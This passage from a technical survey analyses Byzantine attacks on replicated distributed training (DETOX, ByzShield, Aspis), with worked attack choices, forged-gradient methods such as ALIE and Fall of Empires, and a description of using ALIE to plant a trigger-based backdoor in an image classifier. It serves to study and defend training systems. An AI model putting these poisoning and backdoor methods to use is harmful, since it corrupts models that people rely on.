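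Adding copies can increase the worst-case distortion even when it lowers the average. If the same 15 workers form three groups of five, six randomly placed attackers distort 0.29 of the gradients on average, down from 0.34 with groups of three. If the attackers choose their groups, they capture two of the three and distort 0.67, up from 0.60. The published comparison for 35 workers and five copies contains an error, because its baseline column divides the number of attackers by 25 instead of 35. For four attackers, it lists the baseline as 0.16, which makes the groups look better at 0.14, but the correct baseline is 0.11, so the groups do worse.

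DETOX's vote also leaves the server fewer vectors for robust aggregation. With 15 workers and four attackers, Multi-Krum needs 11 vectors without redundancy and has 15. After the vote, only five vectors remain, two of which may be false, and Multi-Krum would need seven. With six attackers, the median of 15 unreplicated gradients stays within the range of the honest ones, because nine are honest. Under DETOX, three of the five winning vectors would be false, enough to control the median. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy saw a milder case when training with 25 workers and three attackers, where the plain median was more accurate than DETOX.

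The gap between random and chosen placement of attackers widens in large clusters. Rajput and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the server estimated the mean of a set of random vectors, using 220,000 simulated workers, 11 copies and 19,958 Byzantine workers. Placed at random, that many attackers win about 3 of the 20,000 votes on average, but they could win 3,326 by choosing their groups.

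However, the attack's distortion fraction is always less than 2q/K, so an attacker who controls fewer than one worker in 40 distorts less than 5% of the gradients. A robust rule applied directly to all the winning vectors can tolerate such a small share. For the same batch size, each honest vector in DETOX also averages r times as many samples as in the baseline, so honest vectors lie closer together and a forged vector must stay closer to them to go unnoticed. DETOX may therefore do better than the baseline against some subtle attacks, even if its distortion fraction is slightly higher.

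Averaging the vectors before applying the robust rule can cancel these advantages. Against ALIE, Rajput and colleagues divided the 15 winning vectors into three sets of five and took the median of the three averages. Five Byzantine workers who could choose their groups would control two winning vectors. If the server divided the vectors at random, these two would fall into different sets with probability 10/14, or 71%. The attackers would then corrupt two of the three averages and could move the median arbitrarily far, although they made up only 11% of the workers.

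### Drawing new groups at every step

One defence is to reshuffle the groups at each step. The server already sends out new samples every time, so changing which workers receive the same ones adds little overhead. This helps only if the attacker cannot change which workers it controls after the server has drawn the new groups.

Reshuffling the groups weakens an intruder that took over the best workers for attacking the original groups and cannot switch to others. Its workers are now placed at random, so in the example with 15 workers, its average distortion fraction falls from 0.20, 0.40 or 0.60 to the random values of 0.029, 0.154 or 0.341. Knowing the new groups does not raise these averages, but it tells the intruder at which steps it holds a majority in some group, so it can behave honestly at all the others. Even knowing every future shuffle in advance would gain it little over a long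 run, because every set of q workers wins about the same share of votes.

If the attacker never knew the groups, reshuffling has the disadvantage of spreading the same average damage over all training runs. Two attackers among 15 workers have a 1 in 7 chance of sharing a group. If the groups are fixed, one run in seven has a false gradient for a fifth of every batch, and the other six have none. If the groups change, every run has false gradients at about one step in seven.

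This difference matters more with six attackers, who capture three of the five groups in 5.4% of random draws. If the server takes the median of the five winning vectors, they control the result. With fixed groups, this never happens in about 95% of runs, but with reshuffling it has a 99.6% chance of happening at least once in the first 100 steps. A single such step can move the model arbitrarily far in the wrong direction unless the server limits the size of each update.

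Reshuffling gives no protection against an attacker who chooses its workers after seeing the new groups, as the attackers in ByzShield's model can. Every division consists of K/r separate groups of r workers, so the attacker can repeat the procedure and distort ⌊q/r'⌋ · r/K of the gradients at every step. Konstantinidis and colleagues do reshuffle in Aspis+, a variant of their detection scheme, but only against a random set of attackers that stays fixed for a number of steps. They do so to expose attackers sooner, because each attacker comes to disagree with more of the other workers.

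To exploit new groups, the attacker must learn the division, take over the right workers and return false gradients before the step ends. In one of the tests by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, DETOX took four hours to make 13 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 750, or about 17 seconds per step. An attacker who is one step late holds workers chosen for groups that no longer exist, and can expect to do no better than if it had chosen them at random. An attacker who can predict the server's random draws can prepare its workers in advance, so the server must keep its source of randomness secret.

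A set of q well-chosen workers can capture the same number of groups no matter how often the server reshuffles. Lowering that number requires a different pattern of shared files. ByzShield was the first of these schemes to change the assignment for this purpose.

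## What the attacker sends in place of the true gradient

After the vote, the server holds f winning vectors, c of them false, and combines them with a robust rule such as the median or Krum. A false gradient that wins its vote still does little harm if the robust rule discards it. Papers on replicated training test four kinds of forgery. Reversed gradients and constant vectors are simple to produce. The other two, "Fall of Empires" and "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), exploit the natural spread of honest gradients, and the damage they can do depends on c.

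### False answers have to match

In the implementation by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, two vectors match in the vote only if every entry is identical. Suppose five workers compute a file and the attacker controls three of them. If all three send the same false vector, they win three to two. If only two of them match, they tie with the two honest workers, and if all three differ, the honest workers win because their two vectors match. Adding random noise to disguise the false vector would therefore lose the attacker the majority, unless all the controlled workers add the same noise.

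Malicious workers can easily send matching reversed gradients, because those that compute the same file get the same gradient and only have to agree on a multiplier beforehand. The two subtler attacks use the mean of the gradients from many files. If each worker estimated this mean from its own files, the results would differ slightly, so the workers have to pool their estimates or let one of them compute the forgery for all.

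False vectors for different files need not match, and the attacker is safer if they don't. Honest gradients from different samples are almost never identical, so a server could reject any vector that won the vote on two files. The attacker can avoid this by changing the false vector slightly from file to file, as long as all its workers on the same file send the same version.

### Reversed gradients and constant vectors

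A worker that reverses its gradient returns −a·g instead of the true gradient g, where a is positive. The attack works best against averaging. If all files had the same gradient g, the average of the winning vectors would be

g · (f − c − a·c)/f,

which points the wrong way once a exceeds (f − c)/c. With two false vectors among five, a = 2 is enough. With 28 among 455, a must exceed about 15.

The median limits the effect of a large multiplier. Reversed gradients are also weak against the median because honest gradients for different files often have opposite signs in the same coordinate. Suppose the values in one coordinate follow a normal distribution whose mean is a tenth of its standard deviation. About 46% of files then have a value with the opposite sign to the mean, and reversing those gradients gives values with the same sign as the mean. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy rank this attack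 as the weakest of the three they tried.

A constant vector has the same value in every entry. A large constant shifts an average in one direction, and even a small one can influence signSGD's vote on the sign of each entry. If 5 of 25 winning vectors are false and negative in every entry, the server takes the negative sign wherever at least 8 of the 20 honest vectors are negative. Reversed vectors have less effect, because their signs are almost evenly split wherever the honest signs are. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy therefore tested signSGD with constant vectors.

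### Fall of Empires

Proofs for robust rules usually show that the rule's output stays within some distance of the true gradient. *Fall of Empires* argues that such a bound does not guarantee progress. For small steps, the loss falls only if the inner product of the output and the true gradient is positive. Near a minimum the true gradient is short, so a vector can lie close to it and still point the opposite way.

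The attacker sends −ε·ḡ, where ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients and ε is positive. This is similar to sending a reversed gradient, except that every false vector reverses the mean rather than its own file's gradient, so they all point in a harmful direction. The attacker also adjusts ε to suit the server's aggregation rule.

The attacker should use a large ε against the median. If the false values lie beyond all the honest ones and make up just under half of the total, the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. For this case, a theorem in the paper shows that, with h honest vectors and a standard deviation of at least σ in each coordinate, the median points the wrong way on average if every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1). DETOX with two false vectors among five meets these conditions, with a threshold of about 0.71σ.

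The attacker should use a small ε against Krum. Krum favours vectors with close neighbours, and identical false vectors are at distance zero from each other. In the paper's example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and selects the value with the lowest score. Each false value has two neighbours at distance zero and scores 0.0244. The lowest score among the honest values is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

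The theorem for Krum requires more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which is 52 for ε = 0.5 and 884 for ε = 0.1. The attack worked with far fewer in tests on CIFAR-10, where 11 Byzantine workers out of 25 defeated Krum with small values of ε, and even with ε = 1, but failed with ε = 10. The failure at ε = 10 explains why Krum had survived an earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues, in which the attackers sent a very long reversed vector. The median failed against 12 Byzantine workers for both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10, and training stalled when the attackers sent zeros. The attackers made up 44% of the workers in the Krum tests and 48% in the median tests, close to the most that either rule allows.

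### A Little Is Enough

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) chose false gradients that lie within the spread of the honest ones. They assumed that the honest values in each coordinate follow a normal distribution. An attacker who wants to raise the median sets its false values a little above the mean. If enough honest values are higher still, they and the false values form a majority, so the median cannot be lower than the false values.

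The preprint states the method for workers without redundancy. After a vote, the f winning vectors take the place of the workers and the c false ones take the place of the Byzantine workers. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates how many honest values must lie beyond the false one: s = ⌊f/2 + 1⌋ − c.
2. It finds the largest z for which Φ(z) < (f − s)/f, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
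3. For each coordinate j, it estimates the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the gradients.
4. It sends μⱼ + zσⱼ in every coordinate.

In the preprint's example, 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, so s = 26 − 24 = 2. The fraction (50 − 2)/50 is 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. Baruch and colleagues expect enough honest values to lie beyond this point "with high probability". But only the 26 honest workers can supply those values, and the formula divides by all 50. On average, about one of the 26 values lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and the chance of two or more is about 28%. If the formula counted only honest workers, the fraction would be (f − c − s)/(f − c), or 24/26, and z would be about 1.43.

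In the preprint, workers send updated parameters instead of gradients. Training subtracts the gradient, so raising a parameter corresponds to lowering its gradient. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* therefore subtracts the standard deviation. It writes both attacks as ḡ + ζ·v. For ALIE, v is minus the vector of standard deviations and ζ = 1. For Fall of Empires, v is −ḡ and ζ = 1.1, so the workers send −0.1ḡ. The Fall of Empires vector shrinks with the gradient as training converges, but ALIE's shift persists as long as honest gradients differ.

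ALIE also gets past Krum. Let S be the sum of the squared standard deviations over all coordinates. If honest gradients vary independently, the squared distance between two of them is about 2S, while the squared distance from the forgery to each of them is about (1 + z²)S. For any z below 1, the forgery is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. Bulyan has the same weakness because its first stage uses Krum. With 12 Byzantine workers among 51, that stage keeps 27 vectors, and if all 12 forgeries are among them, the forged share of the vectors rises from 24% to 44%.

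The attacker doesn't need to be omniscient, because it can estimate the means and standard deviations from the gradients its own workers compute honestly. An omniscient attacker can calculate them directly.

### How much damage a small shift does

Baruch and colleagues first measured the effect of shifting every worker's parameters with no defence in place. A shift of half a standard deviation reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, on which workers' parameters vary more and an attacker can therefore shift them further.

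They then trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the workers Byzantine and a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy started below 60% and fell by a relative 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. Averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the shift to a fifth of its size. But a server can't rely on averaging, because the attacker can have one of its workers send an enormous vector while the rest continue with ALIE.

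The shifts in these tests were larger than the formula allows. The MNIST test had 12 Byzantine workers among 51, for which the formula gives z = 0.60, but Baruch and colleagues used 1.5. The formula is a condition for controlling the median, and larger shifts can still harm rules that select or average whole groups of values.

ALIE can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern. The attacker trains a model to respond to the pattern, penalises departures from the honest mean in proportion to each coordinate's spread, and clips every parameter to within zσ of that mean. With z = 0.2 and 24% of workers Byzantine, a white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image produced the chosen answer in 81% of cases under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to 55.6% under the trimmed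 mean and 52.5% under Krum. The tests of replicated schemes discussed here measure only ordinary accuracy or loss, so they would not reveal such a backdoor.

The published version of *A Little Is Enough* states more clearly that the attack works only if different workers' gradients vary enough to conceal it. The NeurIPS review of the paper (2019) asked for a clearer threat model, because some of the defeated rules may still be robust in the settings their designers intended.

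### How the number of distorted files limits the shift

The median has a limit that no forgery can exceed. If all c false values lie on the high side, the median cannot rise above the s-th largest honest value, however extreme the false values are. An enormous false value always reaches this limit, while ALIE's may stop short of it. Against the median alone, the attacker gains nothing from ALIE's restraint, which is useful only because the same forgery also gets past rules that discard distant vectors. For normally distributed gradients, the limit lies on average about

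1.25 · c/(f − c)

standard deviations from the mean.

The next table applies these formulas to 15 workers, four of them Byzantine, with three copies of each file in the replicated schemes. The counts of false vectors come from the best attack on each scheme, and later sections explain the counts for ByzShield and Aspis. The other figures are calculated from the formulas and are not published results.

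| Scheme | False vectors | Honest values needed (s) | z, preprint's formula | z, counting honest values only | Average limit for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 of 15 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| DETOX | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| ByzShield | 5 of 25 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Aspis | 28 of 455 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An attacker with a smaller share of false vectors must stay closer to the mean, because it needs more honest values to lie farther from the mean than its own. By this measure, the shift under Aspis is between a tenth and a fifth of that under DETOX, depending on the column.

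But the standard deviation also differs between schemes. A file's average gradient varies less if the file contains more samples, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. If all four schemes process the same batch, Aspis has to divide it into 455 small files with noisy gradients, whereas DETOX has five large files. Suppose that the batch has 6,825 samples and that the gradients of single samples have a standard deviation of 100 in some coordinate. The limits then become:

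| Scheme | Samples per file | Standard deviation between files | Limit with 2 attackers | Limit with 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 455 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| DETOX | 1,365 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| ByzShield | 273 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Aspis | 15 | 25.8 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

ByzShield and Aspis reduce the possible shift considerably when there are two attackers, but with four, their smaller files cancel almost all of this advantage. If the attacker uses ALIE with the z that counts only honest values, the shift is larger in Aspis (2.0) than in ByzShield (1.5) or DETOX (1.2). When few files are distorted, the limit on the shift for a given batch grows with c/√f, so the distortion fraction c/f understates how vulnerable schemes with many small files are to these attacks.

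Even without an attack, the average gradient of this batch has a random error of about 1.2. Random errors largely cancel over many steps, but an attacker can push in the same direction at every step.

### Tests on replicated training

One experiment by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy avoids the problem of file size, because with 25 workers ByzShield and the baseline both have 25 files. With three attackers, ByzShield had one false gradient and the baseline had three. With five attackers, they had two and five. DETOX had one false gradient among five with either number of attackers. Under ALIE, ByzShield's accuracy was on average at least 20% higher than that of DETOX or the baseline median. This is good evidence that reducing the number of false gradients helps if the files stay the same size.

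With 15 workers, Konstantinidis and colleagues found that Aspis improved average accuracy under ALIE by at least 35% over the baseline median and DETOX, with either two or four attackers. The calculation above predicts a clear advantage for Aspis with two attackers but not with four. The calculation may be too simple, since it treats each coordinate separately and assumes normal distributions. DETOX was also at a disadvantage because its server averaged winning vectors before taking the median. Against Fall of Empires, Aspis was again more accurate than both, and its lead grew with the number of attackers.

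In their linear regression test, by contrast, ALIE did almost no harm to any scheme. The data contained no noise, so the correct parameters fitted every sample exactly. As the model approached those parameters, the gradients of all files shrank to zero, and so did the spread among them, which ALIE relies on. Gradients rarely agree this closely when image classifiers are trained on small random batches, which may be why ALIE does much more damage there.

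### Rules that use more than the spread of the vectors

A server that holds clean data can check whether a gradient is useful, rather than whether it resembles the others. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) gives each worker a reputation score and weights its gradient by it. In the faster of the paper's two algorithms, the server computes a gradient on a small data set of its own and raises a worker's score if the inner product of the two gradients is positive. A worker that always reverses its gradient gets a negative score, which turns its vector back in the right direction. The method can therefore work even if most workers are Byzantine, and one test on CIFAR-10 had seven attackers and one honest worker.

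Regatti and colleagues prove convergence only for attackers who multiply their gradients by random factors from a fixed distribution. They list ALIE and Fall of Empires among the attacks their method withstood in simulations, but ALIE can pass an inner-product test. For example, if the true gradient is (1, −1), each entry has a standard deviation of 10, and the attacker adds z = 0.5 standard deviations to each entry, the forgery is (6, 4). Its inner product with the true gradient is 2, the same as an honest worker's on average, although its second entry has the wrong sign. Reputation is also a weak defence against an attacker who can control different workers at every step.

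In *LiD-FL* (2025), a federated learning method, the server keeps a list of models instead of having to end with one correct model. At least one model on the list is guaranteed to be acceptable. The server needs to know only a lower bound on the share of honest participants, and that share may be below one half. If most participants are honest, the list shrinks to a single model. The convergence theorem assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, which excludes most neural networks. In replicated training, the server could choose from such a list by testing each model on data it never sent to the workers.

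## ByzShield: spreading the shared gradients so that fewer can be outvoted

All workers in a DETOX group process the same files, so two attackers in a group of three control the group's output. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's ByzShield keeps the majority vote and the number of copies, but distributes the files so that any two workers share at most one. With 15 workers and three copies of each file, two attackers can distort one file in 25 under ByzShield, compared with one in five under DETOX.

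### Assigning files with Latin squares

A Latin square of size l is an l × l grid filled with l symbols so that each occurs once in every row and column. Two Latin squares are orthogonal if, when one is laid over the other, every pair of symbols occurs in exactly one cell.

For 15 workers with a load of five, the server splits the batch into 25 files and arranges them in a 5 × 5 grid, numbered from 0 to 24 row by row. It then uses three orthogonal Latin squares. With rows i and columns j counted from 0, the symbol in each cell is the remainder of

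αi + j

after division by 5, where α is 1 for the first square, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. Each square provides the assignments of five workers, one per symbol, and a worker receives the files in the cells that contain its symbol. In the first square, the symbol 0 occupies the cells (0,0), (1,4), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1), so worker 0 receives files 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21. The full assignment is as follows:

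| First square | Files | Second square | Files | Third square | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 0 | 0, 9, 13, 17, 21 | Worker 5 | 0, 8, 11, 19, 22 | Worker 10 | 0, 7, 14, 16, 23 |
| Worker 1 | 1, 5, 14, 18, 22 | Worker 6 | 1, 9, 12, 15, 23 | Worker 11 | 1, 8, 10, 17, 24 |
| Worker 2 | 2, 6, 10, 19, 23 | Worker 7 | 2, 5, 13, 16, 24 | Worker 12 | 2, 9, 11, 18, 20 |
| Worker 3 | 3, 7, 11, 15, 24 | Worker 8 | 3, 6, 14, 17, 20 | Worker 13 | 3, 5, 12, 19, 21 |
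| Worker 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | Worker 9 | 4, 7, 10, 18, 21 | Worker 14 | 4, 6, 13, 15, 22 |

The five workers of a square together hold each of the 25 files once, so every file has three copies, one from each square. Two workers from the same square share no file, because their symbols occupy different cells.

Two workers from different squares share exactly one file. For example, a file that belongs to both worker 0 and worker 11 must satisfy i + j = 0 and 3i + j = 1, counting only remainders after division by 5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2i = 1, which only i = 3 satisfies, since 2 × 3 = 6 leaves a remainder of 1. Then j = 2, and the cell in row 3 and column 2 contains file 17. The subtraction always gives an equation with exactly one solution because 5 is prime.

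The same method works whenever l is a prime or a power of a prime. At most l − 1 Latin squares of size l can be mutually orthogonal, so r must be smaller than l. The cluster must have K = rl workers, which allows sizes such as 15, 21 and 35. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy argue that this is not a serious restriction, because cloud providers offer many suitable cluster sizes.

### An attack worked by hand

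With three copies of each file, an attacker wins the vote on every file that at least two of its workers share. Suppose it controls workers 0, 5 and 10. All three have file 0, and no two of them share any other file, so they distort only file 0. Any two of them could have done this without the third.

Workers 0, 5 and 11 are a better choice for the attacker. Workers 0 and 5 share file 0, workers 5 and 11 share file 8, and workers 0 and 11 share file 17. The attacker wins all three votes two to one, but honest workers outvote it on the other nine files that its workers compute.

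The attacker can continue in this way, each time adding a worker that shares files with as many of its existing workers as possible:

| Attackers (q) | Worker added | Files newly distorted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (joins worker 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8, 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 22 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5, 13, 24 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 2, 9, 11, 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 10, 19 | 14 |

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy used a computer to try every possible set of workers and found the same six totals, so no choice of attackers in this cluster does more damage than the sets in the table.

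Each new worker up to the sixth adds at least as many distorted files as the one before, because it has more partners to share files with. The seventh adds only two, because workers 7 and 12 have already distorted file 2, which it shares with them.

### The bound from graph expansion

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also derived a bound that does not require a search. They treat the assignment as a graph, with workers on one side, files on the other and a line from each worker to each of its files. The graph expands well if every small set of workers is connected to many different files. Good expansion limits the attacker because q workers hold only ql copies in total, and the more files these copies are spread over, the fewer files have enough of them to win a vote.

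The measure of expansion comes from a K × K matrix whose entry for two workers is the number of files they share, divided by lr. Each diagonal entry is l/(lr) = 1/r. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the second largest, μ, measures how concentrated the sharing is within separate clusters of workers. In DETOX, μ is 1 because workers share files only within their own group, while in the Latin-square assignment it is 1/r.

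A known lemma about such graphs guarantees that any q workers together reach at least

β = (ql/r) / (μ + (1 − μ)q/K)

files. The rest of the argument counts copies. A distorted file uses up at least r' = (r + 1)/2 of the attackers' copies, and every other file they reach uses up at least one. If c files are distorted, then ql ≥ cr' + (β − c), which rearranges to

c ≤ (ql − β)/(r' − 1).

In the example with four attackers, ql is 20 and μ is 1/3, so the formula gives β = 13.04. With three copies, r' − 1 is 1, so the attackers can distort at most 20 − 13.04 = 6.96 files. The number of files must be whole, so the bound is six, while the true maximum is five.

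Expressed as a fraction of all files, the bound for μ = 1/r is

2r(q/K)² / (1 + (r − 1)q/K).

When there are few attackers, this bound grows with the square of their share of the workers. If μ is 1, as in DETOX, the same argument gives only 2q/K, which grows in proportion to the share. The next table compares the bound with the search results for 15 workers. Its last three columns give worst-case distortion fractions.

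| Attackers (q) | Distorted files of 25 | Expansion bound | ByzShield | DETOX | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.11 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.29 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.96 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 8 | 10.00 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 12 | 13.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 14 | 16.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Rounded down, the bound is one or two files too high. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy call it very accurate, but it is less accurate with five copies. For 35 workers, 13 of them Byzantine, the bound is 27 distorted files, while the search found 20.

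ByzShield's second way of assigning files uses Ramanujan graphs, which have nearly the best expansion possible for their size. An assignment graph counts as Ramanujan if μ is at most (√(l − 1) + √(r − 1))²/(lr). For 15 workers the limit is 0.78, so the Latin-square assignment, with μ = 0.33, qualifies too. When l is prime and larger than r, the graph construction gives the same numbers of workers and files as Latin squares. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy describe the two assignments as different in general and remark that their worst cases are identical. The worst cases match because the assignments differ only in how they number the files. Moving the file in row i and column j to row i and column −i − j, modulo l, turns one assignment into the other.

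The graph construction does allow r to equal l, which Latin squares cannot. Five copies with a load of five would need five orthogonal squares of size 5, but only four exist. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy used this case, with 25 workers and 25 files, for their main experiments.

### Sharper limits from counting pairs

With three copies, a direct count gives a tighter bound on the damage than expansion does. Every distorted file belongs to at least two attackers, and two attackers share a file only if they come from different squares. Spreading the attackers evenly over the three squares gives the most such pairs, q²/3, so the attackers distort at most q²/3 files. Rounded down, this bound equals the search result for two to six attackers among 15 workers, and for two to eight among 21. There are K²/9 files, so the distorted fraction is at most 3(q/K)². If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine,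 this bound is 3%, compared with 5% from expansion.

*Replica Placement for Availability in the Worst Case* (Li, Gao and Reiter, 2015) had already studied a similar problem in data storage. An adversary who knows where all the copies of each object are stored disables k machines, and an object becomes unavailable once s of its r copies are lost. With s = r' and k = q, this is the same counting problem as choosing which workers to corrupt to win votes.

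One of their lemmas covers placements in which no two machines share more than one object. Suppose k machines are disabled, and an object is lost when at least s of the machines holding it are disabled. Each lost object accounts for at least s(s − 1)/2 pairs of disabled machines, and no pair can count towards two objects, so at most k(k − 1)/(s(s − 1)) objects can be lost. For ByzShield with 25 workers and five copies of each file, s is 3. Five attackers can distort at most three files by this bound and five by the expansion bound, and the search found two. The pair-counting bound is tighter than the expansion bound for up to nine attackers.

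### Where ByzShield does worse than the baseline

Across the six rows of the table for 15 workers, ByzShield's distortion fraction is on average 36% lower than DETOX's. The advantage shrinks from 80% with two attackers to 7% with seven. ByzShield also has a lower distortion fraction than training without redundancy for up to five attackers. With six, attackers distort 0.48 of the files under ByzShield and 0.40 without redundancy, even though ByzShield uses three times as much computation.

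The same reversal occurs in all four clusters for which Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy published results. The next table shows the smallest number of attackers at which ByzShield has the larger fraction.

| Workers | Copies | Attackers | Share of workers | ByzShield | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 6 | 40% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 3 | 8 | 38% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 5 | 10 | 40% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
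| 35 | 5 | 13 | 37% | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The reversal does not appear in the published table for 35 workers, because the error in the baseline column raises the value for 13 attackers to 0.52. The scheme nominally allows any number of attackers below half the cluster, but it reduces the fraction only while attackers make up less than roughly 35–40% of the workers.

An attacker who controls fewer than r' workers cannot distort any file. One sentence in *ByzShield* wrongly extends this guarantee to q = r'. Under the paper's own theorem, r' attackers can distort one file, as workers 0 and 5 do in the example.

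The theorem also gives exact values for slightly larger q. With more than three copies, the attacker distorts one file when r' ≤ q < r and two when q = r. Two files share at most one worker, so winning both votes takes at least 2r' − 1 = r workers. The damage then rises quickly. With 25 workers and five copies, five attackers distort two files but six distort four, because the six can be chosen so that each holds two of the four files and each file has three of them among its five workers.

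### A floor for every assignment

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy show that ByzShield's assignment is better than fixed groups, but they do not show how much better another assignment could be. We derive a limit below, which is not a published result.

Suppose the attacker picks its q workers at random. Each file has r workers, and the probability that at least r' of them are Byzantine depends only on K, q and r, so it is the same for every file in every assignment. This probability equals the average distortion fraction over all choices of q workers. The worst choice does at least as much damage as the average one, so no assignment can have a worst case below this average if the server relies on majority voting alone.

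The floor is the same as DETOX's average distortion when attackers are placed at random, for example 0.154 with four attackers among 15 workers and three copies of each file. A scheme with 25 files can only distort a whole number of them, which raises the floor slightly:

| Attackers (q) | Floor for any assignment | Floor with 25 files | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
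| 4 | 0.154 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.242 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.341 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.446 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

With two or three attackers, no other assignment of 25 files could do better than ByzShield. With four or five, another assignment could save at most one more file, and with six, at most three more.

Two attackers chosen at random distort 0.029 of the batch on average under ByzShield, the same as under DETOX. In DETOX, 15 of the 105 possible pairs of workers belong to the same group, and each of those pairs distorts a fifth of the batch. In ByzShield, 75 pairs share a file, and each distorts a twenty-fifth. ByzShield spreads the same total damage over more pairs, so an attacker who can choose the most harmful pair does only a fifth as much damage as in DETOX.

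An assignment reaches the floor only if every set of q workers does the same damage. Konstantinidis and colleagues use such an assignment in Aspis, the scheme in the next section. They create a separate file for every possible set of r workers, so all sets of q workers are in the same position. With voting alone, four Byzantine workers out of 15 would distort 0.154 of the files. However, the assignment requires 455 files, and each worker has to return 91 gradients at every step.

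A compromise is possible with 35 files. A long-known mathematical arrangement places 15 items in 35 sets of three so that every pair occurs together exactly once. If the items are workers and the sets are files, four attackers form six pairs and distort at most 6/35 of the files, or 0.17. Six attackers form 15 pairs and distort at most 15/35, or 0.43. Both values are below ByzShield's 0.20 and 0.48. Each worker still computes a fifth of the batch but returns seven gradients instead of five.

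In a large cluster with three copies, the floor approaches 3x² − 2x³, where x is the Byzantine share of the workers, and ByzShield's worst case is at most 3x². If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, the floor is 2.8% and ByzShield's worst case is at most 3%. An attacker who chooses its workers would distort about 15% of the gradients in DETOX and 10% in the baseline. Because ByzShield is so close to the floor when attackers are few, a better assignment with the same number of copies could gain almost nothing. A server can go below the floor only if it uses more copies or more information than the vote on each file, such as which workers repeatedly disagree with others.

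### How hard the worst workers are to find

The published worst cases come from exhaustive search. The search covers 6,435 possible sets of attackers for seven among 15 workers, and about 5.2 million for 12 among 25. For 35 workers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy stopped at 13 attackers, which gives 1.5 billion sets, and described larger searches as computationally intractable. In their first paper on Aspis, they wrote that no optimal attack on ByzShield was known, and repeated the search to get figures for comparison.

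Such searches are difficult mainly because they require proof that no other set does more damage, but an attacker only needs a set that does a lot. In the cluster of 15, adding one worker at a time by hand is enough to reach the maximum. The assignment is also fixed, so the attacker can search for as long as it likes before training begins.

Even the proof could take less computation than the published search suggests, because the Latin-square assignment is highly symmetrical. Shifting the grid of files by any number of rows and columns, or multiplying all row and column numbers by the same non-zero number, turns any set of attackers into another that does equal damage. With 35 workers, there are 294 such transformations, which would reduce the 4.5 billion sets of 17 attackers (the largest number below half the cluster) to roughly 15 million that are essentially different.

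Charles, Papailiopoulos and Ellenberg (2017) proved that a related problem is hard, in which an adversary delays workers instead of making them lie. In *Approximate Gradient Coding via Sparse Random Graphs*, the server adds up the answers that arrive in time and multiplies the sum by a constant to make up for those missing from stragglers, the workers that answer too late. Choosing the stragglers that cause the largest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as clusters grow. The proof shows that such a method would also solve the well-known hard problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links among them.

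Charles and colleagues also showed that fixed groups give no such protection. An adversary can quickly identify the groups from the assignment alone, then delay all the workers in one group after another. Charles and Papailiopoulos later co-wrote DETOX, which uses the same groups. As an alternative, the 2017 paper proposed random assignments, in the hope that adversaries with limited computing power would fail to find the worst stragglers.

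Whether particular assignments are hard to attack is a separate question. *Gradient Coding via the Stochastic Block Model* (2018) proposed a partly random assignment but found no settings for which choosing the worst stragglers was provably hard while the average error stayed small. *Gradient Coding Based on Block Designs for Mitigating Adversarial Stragglers* (2019) instead used assignments that limit the damage even if the adversary finds the worst set. Among the codes it compares, the adversary must delay the most workers to cause a given error when the code is based on certain balanced designs, in which every pair of workers shares the same number of tasks.

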